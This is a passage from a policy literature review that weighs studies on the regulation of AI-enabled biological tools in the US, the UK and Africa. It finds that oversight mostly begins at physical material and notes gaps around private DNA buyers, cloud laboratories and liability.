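*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a legal survey, but also the weakest in method. It examines 14 American and 4 British instruments for their bearing on protein engineering and finds no enforceable duty in either country that begins before someone makes physical material. It is a hackathon paper from April 2026 that no lawyers validated, and it predates both new American policies. Its British part relies on strategies and a cybersecurity code, and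 leaves out the DNA screening guidance and the laws on weapons and pathogens. Including these would probably not change the main finding, since they too mostly concern physical material.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) draws on a roundtable of more than 50 people from universities, industry and government. Participants described responsibilities split among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies, and said that oversight has to extend beyond federally funded work. Their discussion is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but they met for only one day, in June 2025, and did not check the law instrument by instrument. The Federation also says that participants did not necessarily endorse its policy options.

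Two larger projects recommend protection at several points but don't audit every rule. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), by Steph Guerra, presents a layered strategy meant to leave room for legitimate research. Sherwood Randall and her colleagues at Harvard consulted widely and treat general-purpose models, biological data, biological tools and laboratory regulation as separate parts of prevention. Outside these countries, Masisi and colleagues reviewed African law and found the same reliance on physical material.

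The gap for private DNA buyers has the strongest support because it follows from the terms of NSTM-6, which NTI reads the same way. The evidence on cloud laboratories comes mainly from Brockmann and colleagues, who studied export controls rather than every law that might apply. The liability gap has the least support. NTI's article raises the right questions, but answering them would require a country-by-country study of liability law and of what existing insurance policies exclude.
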